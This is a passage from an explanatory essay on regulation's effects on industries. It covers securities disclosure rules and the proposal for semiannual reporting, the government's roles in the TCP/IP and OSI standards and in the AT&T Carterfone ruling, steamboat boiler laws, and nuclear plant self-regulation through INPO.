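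Ferrell concludes that disclosure made over-the-counter shares much less volatile than they would otherwise have been. The worst monthly losses also shrank slightly. The worst-performing 5 percent of these shares typically had an adjusted monthly loss of at least 16.2 percent before the law and at least 14.2 percent afterwards.

A problem for Ferrell's interpretation is that variance changed more among the listed companies, whose rules had stayed the same. If a general disturbance tripled their volatility, Ferrell has to assume that it would have affected over-the-counter shares just as much without the law. The listed sample also grew from 1,084 companies to 1,982 between the two periods. If the added companies were smaller and more volatile, part of the rise comes from the change in the sample rather than from the market.

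Ferrell's evidence on returns is weaker than that of Greenstone and colleagues. Average abnormal returns were identical in the two markets over the three years before the law took effect. Shorter periods give a more favourable result, since over-the-counter shares did worse than listed ones in 1962, before Congress took up the matter, and better afterwards. Ferrell calls this suggestive. Greenstone and colleagues attribute the difference between his results and theirs to his not separating companies with four new duties from those that already reported. Companies that already reported made up about three-quarters of the kinds of company he studied, and an effect confined to the remaining quarter would be easy to miss.

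### The smallest companies left instead

In 1999 regulators applied the same disclosure duties to companies on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic listing service for very small companies. Those that did not file reports with the SEC could no longer appear on it. *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005), by Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz, found that a large share of the companies left the board rather than comply. The market value of those that left fell by 6 to 25 percent.

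The companies in Bushee and Leuz's study were far smaller, with an average value of about $9 million in 2005 dollars, against about $280 million for the companies newly covered in 1964. Compliance costs hardly depend on size, which explains much of the difference in results. If reporting costs $100,000 a year, equivalent to a lump sum of about $1 million, that is less than half a percent of the value of a $280 million company but 11 percent of a $9 million one.

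Some of the loss in value may have arisen because investors could reasonably be suspicious of a company that gave up its place on the board rather than publish accounts. Other investors found the shares harder to sell.

The rule required nothing new of companies on the board that had already been filing reports, but their share prices rose and their shares became easier to trade. Removing the companies that didn't file apparently improved the reputation of those that remained, as the idea of shared reputation predicts. The rule helped the market's honest and better-financed companies, while many of the others lost their place in it. A survey of the companies still on the board in 2000 would have missed those losses and made the rule look like a success.

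### Sarbanes-Oxley and the cost of checking controls

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. The accounting profession had lobbied against it, but WorldCom's collapse made opposition politically hopeless. The act made chief executives certify their accounts personally and created a new board to oversee auditors. Its most expensive part, section 404, required managers to assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. It also required an outside auditor to vouch for the assessment.

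Economists who studied share prices around the passage of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act disagreed about whether its effect was positive or negative. Zhang (2007), in *Economic Consequences of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002*, found large negative abnormal returns around the main legislative events. Li, Pincus and Rego (2008) found positive ones, which were larger at companies that had been manipulating their earnings more. As with the 1930s laws, the act's effect was hard to separate from other causes, because it covered nearly every listed company at once, in a month when share prices were falling for several reasons.

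*Corporate Governance and Firm Value* (Chhaochharia and Grinstein, 2007) found that large companies that had to change a lot to meet the 2002 governance rules gained value compared with those that did not, while small companies that had to change a lot lost value. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies on either side of $75 million in publicly held shares, the threshold below which companies could delay complying with section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It found that section 404 made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress intended, but reduced the market value of small companies overall.

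These results fit the pattern from 1964 and 1999. Disclosure rules seem to raise the value of larger companies whose outside shareholders were poorly protected, but to cost the smallest companies more than they gain. Greenstone and colleagues warn against applying the 1964 result directly to Sarbanes-Oxley, which added requirements to a system that was already strict.

Congress responded in 2010 by permanently exempting the smallest companies from the auditor's check. In 2019 the SEC proposed extending the exemption to more companies with low revenue. Jim Hamilton's World of Securities Regulation (2019), a legal blog, reported that the Chamber of Commerce welcomed the idea. The dissenting commissioner, Robert Jackson, said the claimed costs had no basis in evidence. The SEC adopted the wider exemption the following year.

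### Who wants fewer reports now?

American companies have had to report every quarter since 1970. In September 2025 President Trump recommended ending the requirement (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*). In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting each company choose between three quarterly reports and one half-yearly report, in addition to its annual report. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, presents the change as a way to persuade more companies to list their shares.

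The division resembles the one in 1964. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the law that year, published *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), which commends the SEC for reviewing old rules. The Business Roundtable's *Semiannual Reporting*, a letter on behalf of more than 200 chief executives, supports the proposal. So do a committee of corporate finance officers at Financial Executives International and the stock exchange company Nasdaq, which earns money from listings.

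Investors mostly object to letting companies stop reporting quarterly. Goodwin's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), a law firm's summary of the public comments, counts more than 63,000 individual letters, about 99 percent of them opposed. The letter writers were not a random sample of investors, and many copied a template. *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports a survey of 2,500 professional analysts and fund managers, in which 62 percent were opposed and only 32 percent expected companies to keep filing quarterly if they had the choice.

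The SEC estimates that a company would spend about $132,000 a year on the half-yearly report, against $330,000 on the three quarterly ones. The $198,000 saving could matter to a company worth $20 million, but it means almost nothing to the large companies that have asked for the change, including ExxonMobil and a group of drug makers such as Pfizer, Merck and Johnson & Johnson. Eli Lilly expects to switch and still publish its earnings every quarter, according to the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Such a company would still give investors headline figures but would drop two of the three interim reviews by its auditor, along with much of the detail. Executives may also want relief from pressure to meet short-term targets, the reason supporters usually give.

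A smaller company saves more, relative to its size, by moving to semiannual reports, but it also has more to lose because fewer analysts follow it and investors have few other sources of information. Erik Gerding, a former SEC official, expects small and medium-sized companies to switch first, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports*.

Supporters of making quarterly reports optional argue that companies will keep producing them if their investors value them. This is Stigler's argument about private contracts, and it is stronger here than in 1964 because annual audited accounts and the laws against fraud would stay in place. The SEC's proposal also cites evidence from Britain and Singapore that less frequent reporting had little effect on companies' investment decisions. The Council of Institutional Investors' *Comment Letter on the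 SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting* (2026) disputes supporters' other argument, that quarterly reports materially reduce the number of companies that list.

The best reply to the argument for choice is that investors also learn about a company's competitors, suppliers and customers from its report. As with a shared reputation, each company pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. The SEC acknowledges this effect but doesn't estimate its size. In *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?*, Schrand, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the SEC's proposal overstates the benefits of less frequent reporting and understates the harm. The SEC had not adopted the proposal when they published in late November.

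## Did open network standards help the companies that resisted them?

In food, medicine and share trading, the case for rules rested mainly on trust. In computer networks it rests on interoperability, because a network is more useful when it can reach more people and machines. Most of the internet's protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data, spread without any regulator ordering companies to adopt them. Government departments instead bought equipment and paid for networks, and attached conditions to the money. In the American telephone system, by contrast, a regulator ordered an unwilling monopoly to let other companies' equipment onto its lines.

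### What a shared protocol does

In the early 1970s a computer could usually exchange data only with machines on its own network, which often meant machines from the same maker. In 1973 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a project to link networks that worked in different ways, including radio and satellite networks. The goal, Vint Cerf writes in *A Brief History of the Internet & Related Networks*, was for computers to communicate across all of them without having to know how each one worked. Cerf and Robert Kahn designed what became TCP/IP.

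The sending computer cuts a message into small packets. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet the address of its destination, and machines along the way pass it from one network to the next. Packets can arrive late, out of order or not at all. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) numbers them so the receiving computer can put them back in order and the sender can resend any that went missing. A network's owner can keep its existing wires or radios and only has to carry the packets.

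Suppose ten organisations each run a separate network of 20 computers. Each computer can reach 19 others, which makes 190 possible pairs per network and 1,900 in total. If all ten networks connect using the same protocol, each computer can reach 199 others, and the number of pairs rises to 19,900. If each network kept its own protocol, connecting every network to every other would take 45 different translators. When an eleventh network of 20 joins the shared protocol, every existing computer can reach 20 more at no charge to its owner.

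Counting the possible pairs of users overstates the gain from a larger network, since most people have no reason to contact most strangers. Still, each new member adds something for the others. A company choosing a protocol has little reason to consider that benefit, but a public buyer that pays for many networks at once has reason to do so.

### The ARPANET changes over

ARPA's network, the ARPANET, had been running since 1969 on an older protocol called NCP, which did not work well across other kinds of network. The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as the standard for all its packet networks. *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) set a deadline of 1 January 1983 for the ARPANET's members to convert.

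During the transition year, a computer that ran only the old protocol could not communicate directly with one that ran only the new one. Postel calculated that if half of the network's 200 computers ran only the old protocol and half ran only the new one, 10,000 pairs (100 × 100), about half of all pairs on the network, would need a relay machine that ran both. The plan therefore relied on most sites temporarily running both protocols, which Postel expected to keep the number of relayed pairs below 4,000.

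The people who ran the computers had to do the work of switching to TCP/IP. Cerf, who managed the programme at ARPA, spent almost five years getting TCP/IP working on as many operating systems as possible before insisting that anyone switch. Cerf (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, recalled that sites then had to convert or leave the network. ARPA shut off the old protocol, NCP, twice in 1982 to show that it could.

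This was a network owner's order to its own users, covering a couple of hundred computers, and it required nothing of IBM or AT&T. Public money then spread TCP/IP much more widely. The Defense Department paid universities and a contractor to write versions for popular operating systems, including IBM's, according to *The Department of Defense*, part of History of Computer Communications, an online history of the industry. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, required TCP/IP on the network it was building to connect universities to its supercomputers. A UNC timeline, *The Origin and First Decade of the Internet*, counts 100 universities on that network in 1985.

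### IBM and Digital back other systems

The big computer makers already had their own network systems. IBM had sold one since 1974, and Digital Equipment, which became the second-largest computer maker, had DECnet. A customer whose network ran on IBM's system had a good reason to buy its next computer from IBM.

Suppose customers buy 100 computers a year and one company sells 60 of them. Because its customers can't easily mix brands, it earns a profit of 50 on each, or 3,000 in total. An open standard lets them mix brands, and the profit per computer falls to 20. The company now has to sell 150 computers to earn the same amount. The market would have to grow to 250 computers a year if the company keeps its 60 percent share, or to 500 if its share drops to 30 percent. Managers who accepted the standard would be relying on growth that hadn't happened yet.

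IBM and Digital publicly supported an open alternative to TCP/IP called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of protocols that committees of companies and governments were writing through the International Organization for Standardization. When a panel of the US National Research Council compared TCP with its OSI counterpart in the mid-1980s, representatives of IBM and Digital testified in favour of OSI.

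It's hard to tell whether IBM and Digital's support for OSI was resistance. Backing OSI let both companies keep selling their own systems while few OSI products existed. But most governments expected OSI to win, and Digital had already adopted a preliminary form of it for connecting its equipment, according to the Computer History Museum's *Internet History of 1980s*. IBM also hedged by joining the telephone company MCI and Merit, a Michigan university network, in a 1987 contract to run the NSF's TCP/IP network.

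The hedge earned IBM little directly. The online service AOL later paid about $35 million for the company that IBM, MCI and Merit had set up to run the network. In 1993 IBM lost about $8 billion, mostly because customers were replacing its large computers with smaller, cheaper ones. Open networks made that easier, but they were only one cause. IBM recovered by selling services, including making different companies' systems work together. In 1999 it sold its networking technology to Cisco for about $2 billion. Cisco had started in 1984 as a maker of routers, which pass packets between networks, so it had no older system to protect.

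Digital gained from TCP/IP while promoting a rival standard, OSI. Many universities on the early internet used Digital's computers because the most popular free version of TCP/IP ran on them. The company then redesigned DECnet, its own networking system, around OSI. Despite these gains, Digital lost heavily in the 1990s as customers moved to personal computers and cheaper workstations, and Compaq bought it in 1998. The internet probably did not cause this decline.

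IBM had a similar experience with the personal computer. It built its 1981 model from other companies' parts and did not demand exclusive contracts, so rivals could copy it. Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, attributes this largely to IBM's fear of the monopoly case that the US government had been pursuing since 1969. In his draft paper *Antitrust and Industrial Policy*, he also offers the explanation that IBM did not see how valuable the computer would be. IBM's design became the standard for a huge industry, but IBM sold its own PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

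### Washington orders the wrong protocols

The National Research Council panel reported in February 1985 that TCP and the OSI alternative had few functional differences, but it advised the Defense Department to accept both immediately and eventually move to OSI alone. The department agreed, which meant the government was planning to abandon the TCP/IP network it had built. A senior official noted, however, that no commercial OSI products were available yet.

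The order to buy OSI products covered every federal agency. The government adopted the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP) in February 1989 and enforced it from August 1990, according to *GOSIP Overview*, a government contractor's guide. Agencies then had to specify GOSIP whenever they bought new networking products or made a major upgrade. NIST's *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) replaced the first version in April 1991.

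TCP/IP's supporters had used the delay well. In August 1986 Dan Lynch, who had helped manage the ARPANET's changeover, held a workshop where the protocol's designers taught 65 equipment makers how to use it. By 1987 more than 140 companies were selling or developing TCP/IP products. A marketing manager at one of them said TCP/IP had five or six times as many customers and suppliers as OSI, and said of OSI that "there's no product".

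Federal network managers complied with the GOSIP mandate on paper. *GOSIP & compliance* (Purvy, 2022), a message to a mailing list of internet veterans, quotes a history of the episode in which many administrators kept TCP/IP running because the mandate covered what agencies bought but not what they used. Andy (2022), another member of the list, was sure that one of the required OSI plans "just went on a shelf". Recollections after thirty years are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the government's 1995 decision to revise the standard and let agencies buy TCP/IP.

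### Why one order worked

The same government ordered the use of TCP/IP and, within a decade, the purchase of OSI products. The most important difference was that TCP/IP already worked. Cerf's group had it running on many operating systems before anyone had to adopt it. OSI products barely existed, and officials hoped that government purchases under GOSIP would persuade companies to finish them.

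The ARPANET order also required sites to use the protocol, and ARPA could cut off any that didn't. An agency could comply with GOSIP by buying OSI software and never using it. A stricter rule might not have helped, because a federal office that actually switched to OSI in 1990 would have lost direct contact with more than 300,000 computers on the internet. In the earlier example, the first 20-computer network to leave the shared protocol would have cut each of its computers' reach from 199 others to 19. ARPA had made everyone switch at once, when there were only about 250 computers.

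Who wrote the protocols mattered too. ARPA paid a small group with one purpose, while OSI's committees had to satisfy computer makers and telephone companies with competing products to protect. OSI's open process was slower partly because some of the companies involved would lose money if it finished. A standard with few commercial backers could easily have failed, but TCP/IP survived its early years because the government paid for it. It's therefore misleading to say that the market simply preferred it.

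Luck also played some part. In 1985 experts advised choosing OSI, and a committee that followed their advice would have been acting sensibly. The Defense Department chose TCP/IP early and on a small network, where a mistake would have been easy to reverse, as it may still be for the young protocols that connect AI agents. GOSIP's choice of OSI covered every federal purchase, but agencies could ignore it, so that mistake also did fairly little harm, mostly to companies that had spent money on OSI products.

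### AT&T and the radio cradle

Until the 1960s AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, owned most American telephone lines and the telephones attached to them. AT&T's terms of service barred customers from attaching any equipment that the telephone company had not supplied. In 1956 a federal court ruled that AT&T could not use this rule to stop people using the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece to keep conversations private. The court said customers had a right to use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". AT&T allowed the cup but kept a broad ban on other devices.

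Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It was a cradle that held a telephone handset and connected the call to a two-way radio without wiring the radio to the telephone line, so that someone on an oil rig could speak to an office. Carter sold about 3,500 of them, and AT&T told its customers that they could lose their telephone service for using one. Carter sued, and the court passed the dispute to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service.

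AT&T defended its ban on outside equipment by arguing that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part, and that makers of outside equipment would resist improvements that made their products obsolete. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) rejected both arguments. The telephone companies could still ban devices that did real harm, and they could set reasonable technical standards and change them as the network improved. Owners of outdated devices would have to alter them or stop using them. The commission struck out the whole ban, including for devices not yet invented, and ruled that it had been unlawful from the start.

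That decision affected much more than mobile radio. AT&T had let customers attach other companies' modems, the devices that send computer data over telephone lines, to lines they leased full-time. But according to History of Computer Communications, AT&T had kept rivals' modems off the ordinary dial-up network. In August 1968 a manufacturer told a trade magazine that 90 percent of the modem business was on the dial-up network.

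### Couplers, standards and the break-up

The new head of AT&T, H. I. Romnes, took the Carterfone decision well. "We welcome competition," he told Bell executives that September. AT&T soon let customers connect almost any equipment if they rented a small protective device from the telephone company to go between the equipment and the line. Officials later said AT&T had gone further than the decision required, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, Computer Inquiry I and Deregulation 1967-1968*. Dozens of start-ups began making modems.

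The couplers were a compromise, but AT&T undermined it by charging for them. In a case before the California Public Utilities Commission (1973), the local Bell company's charges were $55 to install a coupler and $1.25 a month for each line, or $130 over five years. AT&T's own products did not need a coupler, so customers paid that much more to use a rival's modem. Competitors also complained to the FCC that customers still had to get the part that dialled the number, such as an ordinary telephone, from the telephone company.

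AT&T charged for the couplers because it reasoned that ordinary customers should not pay for computer users' experiments. The economic historian Peter Temin considers the charge a blunder. In *Did regulation keep pace with technology?*, he argues that free couplers would have drawn much less criticism, and that the fee made AT&T look like an enemy of progress in the antitrust suits of the 1970s. The couplers also turned out to be unnecessary. Temin notes that military bases, television networks and small independent telephone companies had connected their own equipment to AT&T's lines for years without evident trouble.

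State regulators sided with AT&T, since its profits on equipment and long-distance calls kept local telephone bills down. In 1973 they published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that this equipment had harmed telephone service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the same data did not show a meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

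In October 1975 the FCC replaced the couplers with technical criteria, and any device that met them could plug straight into the network. The procedures and specifications filled 112 pages, and they applied to AT&T's own equipment too. AT&T and the states fought the rules in court until the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in 1977, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. The rules had much in common with the successful order to adopt TCP/IP. They standardized how products connected, left manufacturers free to design the rest, and followed years in which outside equipment had worked safely.

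The FCC also let other companies sell long-distance lines, beginning with MCI's route between St Louis and Chicago in 1969. Temin thinks the commission was right about equipment and rash about long distance. MCI used the same microwave radio technology as AT&T and was cheaper partly because it built to a lower standard, employed non-union crews and served only a low-cost route. The FCC expected new competitors to put 3 percent of AT&T's revenue at risk, and AT&T correctly warned that the figure was too low.

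In 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T for using its control of the network to shut out rivals in equipment and long distance. AT&T settled in 1982, and in January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven separate firms.

### Did this make room for online services?

Wu argues that the break-up and the FCC's rules opened the way for modem makers such as Hayes and US Robotics, online services such as CompuServe and AOL, and eventually the internet companies. As evidence, Wu cites the answering machine. AT&T had a working prototype by the 1930s but refused to sell the machines or let anyone connect one. The market for answering machines and modems took off only after the government intervened. Wu also points to Japan and Germany, where telephone monopolies faced fewer restrictions and fewer new businesses formed around them.

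The evidence is stronger for the equipment rules than for the break-up. The market for customers' equipment was open before the break-up in 1984, and CompuServe had been selling its service to home users since 1979. The break-up may have helped by removing the local companies' reason to favour AT&T's equipment and services. Wu compares only four American industries and accepts that technology mattered as well as the lawsuits.

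The FCC's treatment of computer services was at least as important. Jason Oxman, a lawyer at the commission, explains in *The FCC and the Unregulation of the Internet* (Oxman, 1999) that the FCC decided in 1971 not to regulate data processing. But telephone companies could enter the business only through separate affiliates and had to treat competitors equally. In the early 1980s the FCC exempted online services from the fees that long-distance companies paid to use local lines. Oxman credits that exemption with making unlimited internet access possible for about $20 a month.

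Oxman's claim that the internet would probably not have developed without the 1975 equipment rules is too strong. Oxman was an FCC lawyer writing about the FCC's achievements, and so not the most sceptical judge of them. The ARPANET ran on leased lines, where the old ban did not apply to outside modems, so universities and large companies could have had an internet without the new rules. The rules mattered for homes, which needed cheap modems that worked on ordinary phone lines.

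France complicates Wu and Oxman's argument. In the 1980s, its state telephone monopoly gave away millions of terminals for a service called Minitel, and French households were booking trains and checking their bank accounts online years before most Americans. So a monopoly could build online services when it wanted to. But Minitel belonged to one company and ran on one country's network. It closed in 2012, while the open American system spread to France as well.

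*The Dynamics of Productivity in the Telecommunications Equipment Industry* (1992), by the economists Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes, found that the equipment industry's productivity grew faster after deregulation. The gain came from productive factories expanding while unproductive ones shrank or closed, not from faster improvement at the average factory, so some established firms lost business. Many of the firms that benefited were foreign. American trade in telephones and similar equipment went from a surplus of $275 million in 1982 to a deficit of $2.6 billion in 1988.

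### What AT&T got

AT&T did badly after the breakup. Its share of American long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about 55 percent a decade later. The settlement did let it enter computing, as it had wanted to, which an earlier settlement in 1956 had prevented. It bought the computer maker NCR for more than $7 billion in 1991, but gave up on the venture five years later after heavy losses. In 2005 SBC, one of the seven local companies AT&T had shed, bought it for about $16 billion and took its name.

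The seven local companies gained more. Households ordered second telephone lines for their modems, and the same wires later carried broadband. Yet in the 1990s these companies opposed the policy that increased this demand. Because internet calls were long and tied up their equipment, they asked the FCC to make internet providers pay the fees that long-distance companies paid, but the FCC refused.

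AT&T's shareholders received shares in all seven local companies, so those who kept them had a stake in the winners as well as the loser. Whether they did better than they would have with an undivided monopoly depends on what such a company would have done with the internet. It would have had regulated prices, little competition and all the local lines, and those lines would have been worth a great deal if it had let online services grow. Its record with the answering machine suggests it would have held those services back.

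## Have safety rules saved some industries from disaster and held others back?

A safety rule can help an industry by preventing an accident that would have frightened its customers, but an accident that doesn't happen leaves no record. Thalidomide is a rare exception, because the drug's victims in Europe showed what an American regulator had prevented. Researchers usually have to compare accident rates before and after a rule, or between companies or countries. Steamboat explosions in America were common enough for such comparisons to work fairly well. Reactor accidents are so rare that the evidence on nuclear power comes mostly from smaller failures.

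### The steamboat law that did little

In the 1830s steamboats carried much of the traffic on American rivers. Their boilers sometimes burst, usually at or near a dock. On most boats the engine's main shaft drove the pump that fed water to the boilers, so the pump stopped whenever the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to save time, so the water level fell and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people. That July, Congress passed the first federal safety law for a private industry.

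The law required owners to have hulls inspected every year and boilers every six months. Federal judges chose the inspectors, who collected $5 from the owner for each inspection, and the law did not define a safe boiler. *Administration and "The Democracy"* (Mashaw, 2008) describes a government survey which found, ten years later, that the judges often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants for the job. The survey also found that captains could choose the most lenient inspector on their route, because boats passed through several districts, and that inspectors competed for the fee.

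Congress also relied on punishment after accidents. A captain or engineer whose negligence killed someone could face a manslaughter charge, and a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence. But federal prosecutors brought only 18 cases in the first ten years. They won nine, and in six of those the government later reduced or cancelled the penalty. One technical requirement made boats more dangerous. The law required iron rods or chains instead of rope between the wheel and the rudder, because rope could burn, but boats became so hard to steer that Congress dropped the requirement in 1843.

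Owners resented the law and complained in an 1840 petition that steamboats were already getting safer and that sailing ships lost far more lives. They were right about at least the first point.

### The law that worked

Congress tried again in August 1852. Under the new law, inspectors received a salary instead of keeping the fees. They had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots, and could revoke their licences. Nine supervising inspectors wrote detailed rules and heard appeals, and an owner could no longer escape an order for repairs by going to another district.

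Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994) report in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* that eastern owners tended to oppose this law, while western owners wanted the government to pay for inspection. Some owners also pushed for licensed engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that these owners wanted to shift training costs onto others, or to stop rivals from saving money by hiring unqualified people. Congress also gave owners something in return by no longer treating an explosion as evidence of negligence.

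Langlois and colleagues studied the western rivers, where most explosions happened, and divided the number of explosions by the distance passengers and crew travelled. The table shows averages of their yearly rates.

| Period | Law in force | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–38 | none for most of the period | 34 | 286 |
| 1839–52 | 1838 law | 9 | 88 |
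| 1853–60 | 1852 law | 2 | 28 |

Langlois and colleagues found a large effect of the 1852 law but no effect of the 1838 law, although both appear to have worked in the table. Their estimates allow for the explosion rate already falling quickly before 1838, as engineers improved boilers and crews gained experience. If that earlier trend had continued, the western rivers would have had about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860, rather than the 47 that occurred.

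Some of that difference may have had other causes. Shortly before 1852, many boats installed a pump that kept working while the boat was docked, which removed the most common cause of explosions. In 1849, the government distributed 10,000 copies of a report on why boilers burst. Langlois and colleagues found no unusual drop in the rate in 1848 or 1850, which makes the law a more likely cause. The expected number of explosions was more than four times the actual number in 1853 but less than twice the actual number in 1860, so the law probably brought forward an improvement that was coming anyway.

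### Did safer boats bring more passengers?

The supervising inspectors reported in 1853 that many former opponents had become the steamboat law's "strongest friends", that insurers preferred inspected boats, and that travellers were regaining confidence. The inspectors had an interest in saying so, though they declined to judge whether the law alone had caused the fall in accidents. A supporter's letter in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the law's first seven months. But Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors*, published that year, complained that inspectors had been too easy on owners and that most boats in one district still did not comply.

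Passenger traffic gives little sign that the law made people trust the boats more. Passenger-miles on the western rivers grew by 55 percent in the five years before the law and 39 percent in the five years after it, then stopped growing. Railways were competing for the same passengers, so traffic might have done worse without the law. The clearer benefit to owners was that fewer boats were destroyed.

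Licensing also let pilots limit competition. In *Life on the Mississippi*, Mark Twain recalled that a new pilot needed the signatures of two licensed pilots. Once every licensed pilot belonged to the same association, the association could decide who entered the trade. This was the kind of protection Stigler described, though it benefited the owners' employees rather than the owners.

The 1852 law left much of its enforcement to local inspectors. In April 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing well over a thousand people. It had a badly patched boiler and was carrying about 2,400 people, though its legal limit was 376. In 1871 Congress put the supervising inspectors under an inspector-general in Washington, according to Ballotpedia's *Steamboat Inspection Service*, and extended licensing to ships' masters and other officers.

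No study comparable to that of Langlois and colleagues covers the years after 1871, so the value of central control is uncertain. Private inspection was also developing. In 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, began inspecting factory boilers as a condition of insuring them. Central inspection could also be done badly. In June 1904, a month after passing inspection, the *General Slocum* caught fire in New York and about 1,000 people died, many of them wearing rotten life jackets.

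### Reactor owners police one another

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, and part of the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the accident destroyed the reactor and frightened people across the country.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered changes to control rooms, more training and more inspections. A presidential commission also urged the industry to set higher standards for itself. Within nine months of the accident, the electricity companies had formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. They did so because they shared a reputation. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*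 explains that the companies recognised any one of them could affect all the others.

INPO sends teams of experienced operators to examine each plant and gives the results privately to the plant's managers. It also shares ratings with the chief executives of the other companies, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who could suffer for its mistakes. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes one chief executive who called chief executives' involvement the key to INPO's success.

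Insurance adds to the pressure. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues on a blog that federal law had made the plants insure one another by requiring each to help pay for an accident at any of them. In 1979 that liability was only $5 million per reactor, so it can't have been the main worry. A more practical threat is that a plant that left INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance. A reactor owner that quits may therefore lose the ability to operate, whereas members of the voluntary pact in the ten-firm example could quit and keep the benefits.

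In *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a surprising success of self-regulation, but one that depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. INPO then pressed the company's directors to act, and the company's two top executives soon left.

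### Were the plants safer and more productive?

The best evidence comes from unplanned reactor shutdowns. Most begin with a scram, an emergency stop that strains the equipment and could set off further failures. In *Learning by Accident?*, David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996) used data on 5,349 operating periods at 47 American reactors between 1976 and 1991 to estimate the risk of an unplanned shutdown, adjusting for the time since a reactor's last refuelling and the length of its last outage.

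The average risk was 20 percent lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49 percent lower in 1986–91. The improvement sped up as the plants aged, whereas ordinary learning is usually fastest when a plant is new. It was also largest at the reactors that had performed worst, which the NRC and INPO had most reason to press. David and colleagues consider it plausible that the reforms played a major part. They cannot separate the NRC's contribution from INPO's because both began working on the problem at the same time.

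A reactor that shuts down less often isn't necessarily safer. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest risk of unplanned shutdown in the sample in 1976–79, yet it had the same valve flaw as its damaged neighbour. Fewer shutdowns remove one cause of accidents, but they don't rule out a fault that has yet to cause trouble.

The early financial gain was modest. At the 27 reactors that improved significantly, owners lost 125 fewer days a year in total and saved about $48 million a year on replacement electricity, or less than $2 million per reactor. Losses rose at 19 other reactors.

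A larger gain came later, from running reactors more of the time. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90 percent in the late 2000s. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that difference is worth about $105 million a year if electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. But reactors still ran only about 66 percent of the time in 1990, when INPO was more than ten years old. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that opening electricity markets to competition and selling reactors to larger operators raised output by about 10 percent. INPO may have made this increase possible by spreading good practices, but competition gave owners a stronger reason to use them.

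### The reactors that nobody built

The companies that build reactors fared much worse than those that run them. New orders in America stopped before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for ending them. American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but demand for electricity then grew much more slowly, and they cancelled dozens of orders before the accident. They placed their last order of that era in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

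Rising costs were another reason, and safety rules contributed to them. Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst critical of nuclear power, estimated in 1981 that the cost of building a reactor rose by 142 percent after inflation between 1971 and 1978, while the cost of a coal plant rose by 68 percent. Both kinds of plant faced expensive labour and materials, so the difference roughly indicates how much of the increase was specific to nuclear power. Komanoff attributed much of it to safety requirements, which multiplied as more reactors opened.

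Costs rose further after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when the NRC's new requirements forced builders to redesign reactors already under construction. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) shows that American reactors finished after the accident cost far more per unit of capacity than earlier ones. French costs rose much more slowly. France also regulated safety, but one state-owned company built dozens of reactors there to a few standard designs. This suggests that changing the requirements during construction, for plants that were all different, did more harm than the strictness of the requirements.

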